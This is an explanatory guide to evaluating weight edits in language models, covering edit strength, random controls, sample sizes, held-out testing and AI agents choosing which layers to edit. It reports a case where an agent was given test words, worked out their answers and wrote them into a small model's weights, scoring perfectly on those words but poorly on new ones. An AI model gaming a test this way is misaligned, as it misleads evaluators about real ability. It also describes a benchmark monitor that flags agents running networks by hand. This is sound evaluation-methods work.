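When comparing edits to different layers, it is probably better to match the average length of the vector each edit adds, relative to the length of the residual stream at that depth, than to match only the number of changed weights. In the model that Koltcov and colleagues edited, activations grew about tenfold with depth, so the same change to a column can add a vector about ten times as long in a late block as in an early one.

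Even a careful match fixes only one strength, and the best strength may differ between layers. Koltcov and colleagues multiplied their agent's edit to layers 15 and 19 by several factors:

| Strength | BLEU, second-order equations | BLEU, polynomial equations | Second-order equations solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.461 | 0.363 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.373 | 86% |
| 0.75 | 0.594 | 0.384 | 78% |
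| 1 | 0.590 | 0.589 | 80% |
| 1.25 | 0.578 | 0.938 | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.542 | 0.942 | 40% |

On polynomial equations, the edit looks almost useless at a strength of 0.75 and excellent at 1.25, but at 1.25 the model also solves far fewer second-order equations. If you compare two layers at a single strength, you could easily pick the wrong one, so each layer needs its own sweep of strengths, with side effects measured at every strength.

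The same applies to the learning rate for trained edits. Wang and Veitch found that smaller sets of heads did better with higher rates, and they trained single heads at 20 times the rate they used for all heads together.

### Compare with random edits of the same shape

In *Writing Weights or Training Them?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) started from the published maths edit to layers 15 and 19 of Qwen3.5-0.8B. They asked GPT-6 Astra to add a second edit for spatial reasoning, and Astra changed 85,519 values in four down-projections. The model then answered 31 of 128 questions about what an observer would see ahead, behind, left or right, and 65 of 200 questions about chains of relative positions.

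Astra's second edit had no measurable benefit. A random change of matched size scored 26 and 67, and the model with only the first edit scored 34 and 69. The result looks like a success only when compared with the original model, which scored 0 and about 38.

The researchers also tested the first edit by shuffling its changes at random within each matrix. Two shuffled versions got 1 and 3 of the 128 observer questions right, compared with an average of 28 for the intact edit. The arrangement of the changes therefore matters, but shuffling is a rather weak control. In each matrix, the original changes all point along one direction, so an input that matches the edit well gets its full effect. If we scatter changes with the same total norm over a matrix of 1,024 by 3,584, a standard estimate for random matrices gives a maximum effect of about

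`1/sqrt(1024) + 1/sqrt(3584) = 0.048`

times the original maximum. A random edit should therefore match the shape of the real one as well as its norm. Different controls also answer different questions:

| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Scattered changes with the same norm | whether any disturbance of this size would help |
| Random direction in the same columns | whether the direction matters |
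| Same direction in random columns of the same matrix | whether the columns matter |
| Best edit that the same method finds in another matrix | whether the matrix matters |

Only the last of these tests the choice of layer. The others are still useful, because comparing layers is pointless if the edit does no better than noise.

One random draw of a control is rarely enough. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) used eight draws of each control for each of 72 failures, though it changed internal states instead of weights. It reports that a correction computed from a clean version of the same example fixed 51.4% of the failures, while random vectors of equal length fixed 2.8%.

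Random edits are much harder to beat when a model fails mostly by looping, since any edit that breaks the loop can help. In *Self-WSP*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3.5-0.8B propose edits to its own weights and kept those that raised its score on practice questions. In one version of the experiment, the best self-edited model scored 31.9% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, up from about 12%. A script that proposed random edits under the same rules reached 32.8%. On the harder MATH-500, self-editing reached 17.3%, while random search found no improvement with the same number of edits.

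It also helps to try a better prompt on the unedited model. Yang and colleagues turned off Qwen's separate thinking mode and asked it to reason in its visible answer. On questions about which of two points is closer to a third, the original model prompted this way got an average of 123 of 128 right, compared with 120 for the edited model with thinking on. On the chains of relative positions, the edited model still did better, with 67 of 200 right against the original's 51.

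### Work out how many problems are needed

If a model gets a share `p` of `n` independent problems right, the standard error of that accuracy is

`sqrt(p(1 - p) / n)`

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains. For Astra's 31 of 128, the standard error is 3.8 percentage points. Its lead over the random edit was 3.9 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 5.2 points if we treat the two results as independent.

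Suppose we edit layer 15 in one copy of a model and the last block in another. Both score around 40%, and we want to detect a difference of 5 points. For an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level, each copy needs about

`(1.96 + 0.84)^2 × 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.05^2 ≈ 1,505`

problems if the two copies answer different ones. If they answer the same problems, only those that exactly one copy gets right can separate them. If this happens on 20% of problems, we need about

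`(1.96 + 0.84)^2 × (0.20 - 0.05^2) / 0.05^2 ≈ 620`

With 48 problems per copy and no pairing, the difference would have to be about 28 points for the test to detect it reliably. A test of that size can show that an edit works, but usually not which of two good layers is better.

Having the models answer each problem several times and averaging the results also helps, because their answers vary between tries. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with 164 coding problems, where two typical models must differ by 11 points to reach significance without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to get the same effect, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the noise.

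Testing 100 facts with five rewordings each gives fewer than 500 independent results, because a model that fails on one rewording will often fail on the others. Miller found that accounting for related questions made the standard error up to three times larger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole questions instead of single rewordings. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise.

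This second check can catch problems that a formula misses. When Koltcov and colleagues ran the same unedited model on a second computer, only 70 of 150 answers matched those from the first, even though the model always picked its most likely token. The average score barely changed, but running all the candidates on the same machine is still safer.

Finally, it helps to decide in advance what would count as better. Yang and colleagues required an average gain of at least ten percentage points, and the worst of three runs had to beat the comparison model's best run. None of their additional weight edits met both conditions, but several gradient-trained adapters did.

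### Test the winner on new data

When we test many layers, the highest score usually overstates how good that layer is. If editing any of the 24 down-projections in Qwen3.5-0.8B gave a true accuracy of 40%, and we tested each on a separate set of 500 problems, the highest score would still average about 44% by luck. A search over layers therefore needs one set of problems for choosing the layer and another for measuring how good it is.

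Ling and colleagues measured the size of this effect. In a later version of their experiment, they ran 24 searches per benchmark and selected the three with the largest validation gains. These three gained an average of 46.5 points on GSM8K and 16.6 on MATH-500 in the final tests. Six searches they had picked before seeing any results gained only 24.7 and 7.7 points. Small practice sets were also a problem. When the model tested its edits on two batches of 32 questions, more than 40% of the rounds that kept an edit lowered validation accuracy.

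An edit can memorise the problems used during the search, so it also needs testing on other problems. Skianis and Likas gave Gemini 4 Argon a list of test words without their answers and asked it to edit a small model for the task. Gemini worked out the answers and wrote them into the weights, so the small model got 100% on those words. On 30 other words, it got between 0% and 17% for antonyms, capitals and French translations.

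The new data should include rewordings, unrelated questions and a test of general ability. Each of these can reveal a different failure:

- **Rewordings.** Fable's edits in the same study mostly failed when the prompt used different labels, as described earlier.
- **Unrelated questions.** Yang and colleagues trained adapters that answered nearly all their spatial questions correctly. On questions about which of two points is closer, accuracy then fell from 94% to between 0% and 2%. The adapted models treated these as relative-position problems and often answered "upper-right" when the choices were B and C.
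- **General ability.** Two of Gemini's arithmetic edits worked on every new number. But they raised perplexity from about 17 to 34 in one case and to 752,686 in the other.

A good test checks the answers that the model writes as well as the probabilities it assigns. In one experiment, Koltcov and colleagues' agent removed 21% of a model's hidden units, and the model still classified emotions about as well as before when the label with the highest probability counted as its answer. But when the model had to write the label itself, the share of answers that named one of the seven allowed emotions fell from 39% to 2%.

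### When an AI agent picks the layer

A good edit by an agent does not show that the agent understood the weights. The agent may have tried many edits, or a simple script might have done as well.

Koltcov and colleagues tested the second possibility on emotion classification. They scored the model with macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each emotion, then averages across all seven. The unedited model scored 0.100 on one held-out set and 0.175 on another. The agent's three edits raised the scores to 0.396–0.451 on the first set and 0.455–0.476 on the second. The researchers then built a classifier with ridge regression, a standard statistical method, and wrote it into the embedding table rows that one of the agent's runs had chosen. It scored 0.424 on the first set and 0.464 on the second.

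So the agent's main contribution was finding where to edit, and Koltcov and colleagues did not test whether a script could have found those rows too. The exact location also doesn't seem to have mattered much. In another run, the agent put its classifier in the last block's down-projection and scored 0.396 and 0.455.

In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) try to separate understanding from trial and error by controlling how often an agent can run the network. Some of the benchmark's 42 tasks allow no forward passes. The agent works in an isolated environment without the usual software for running models. A monitor checks the agent's calculations for a weight matrix applied to activations, followed by a nonlinear function and another weight matrix, since this amounts to running the network by hand. Any run that appears to break the rules scores zero until a person reviews it.

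An agent could also remember from its training which weights to change in a well-known model. To prevent this, the benchmark rotates and reorders its networks' internal coordinates without changing their behaviour, which makes a memorised column number useless.

Scores run from 0 to 1 and fall if an edit harms other abilities, changes many weights or uses many forward passes.

| Task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
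|---|---|---|
| Reading what a network does | 0.744 | 0.928 |
| Repairing a network | 0.404 | 0.571 |
| Recognising impossible edits | 0.492 | 0.260 |
| Writing a network from scratch | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Compressing a network without data | 0.207 | 0.220 |

(GPT-6.1-sol skipped four repair tasks about reasoning loops, so its repair score is not directly comparable.)

These agents can evidently learn a lot from weights alone, but they have much more trouble repairing language models under these limits. So successful repairs elsewhere plausibly depended a lot on trial runs. Trial and error is a good way to find an edit, but an agent that relies on it may settle on the first layer that works.

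The order in which an agent sees the layers may also influence its choice. Ling and colleagues showed Qwen3.5-0.8B a list of 318 editable tensors. When the list ran from the first layer to the last, 62% of valid edits were in layer 0. That fell to 2.9% when the list was in random order, close to the layer's 4.4% share of the list. The model already showed this preference in its first proposal of each round, before it had seen the result of any edit in that round.

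Among other differences between the two versions, the ordered list required the model to choose a layer first and then a tensor within it. Reversing the list would have been a cleaner test, but Ling and colleagues did not try it. The ordered version also produced better models, with a best GSM8K score of 61.0% compared with 31.9% for the other version, so a biased choice can still lead to a good location.

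A 0.8-billion-parameter model is probably more suggestible than GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Still, the searches that ended in the last block could easily be repeated with the matrices reordered and the layer numbers removed from their names. WeightBench's scrambling does not test for this habit, because it leaves the order of the blocks unchanged.
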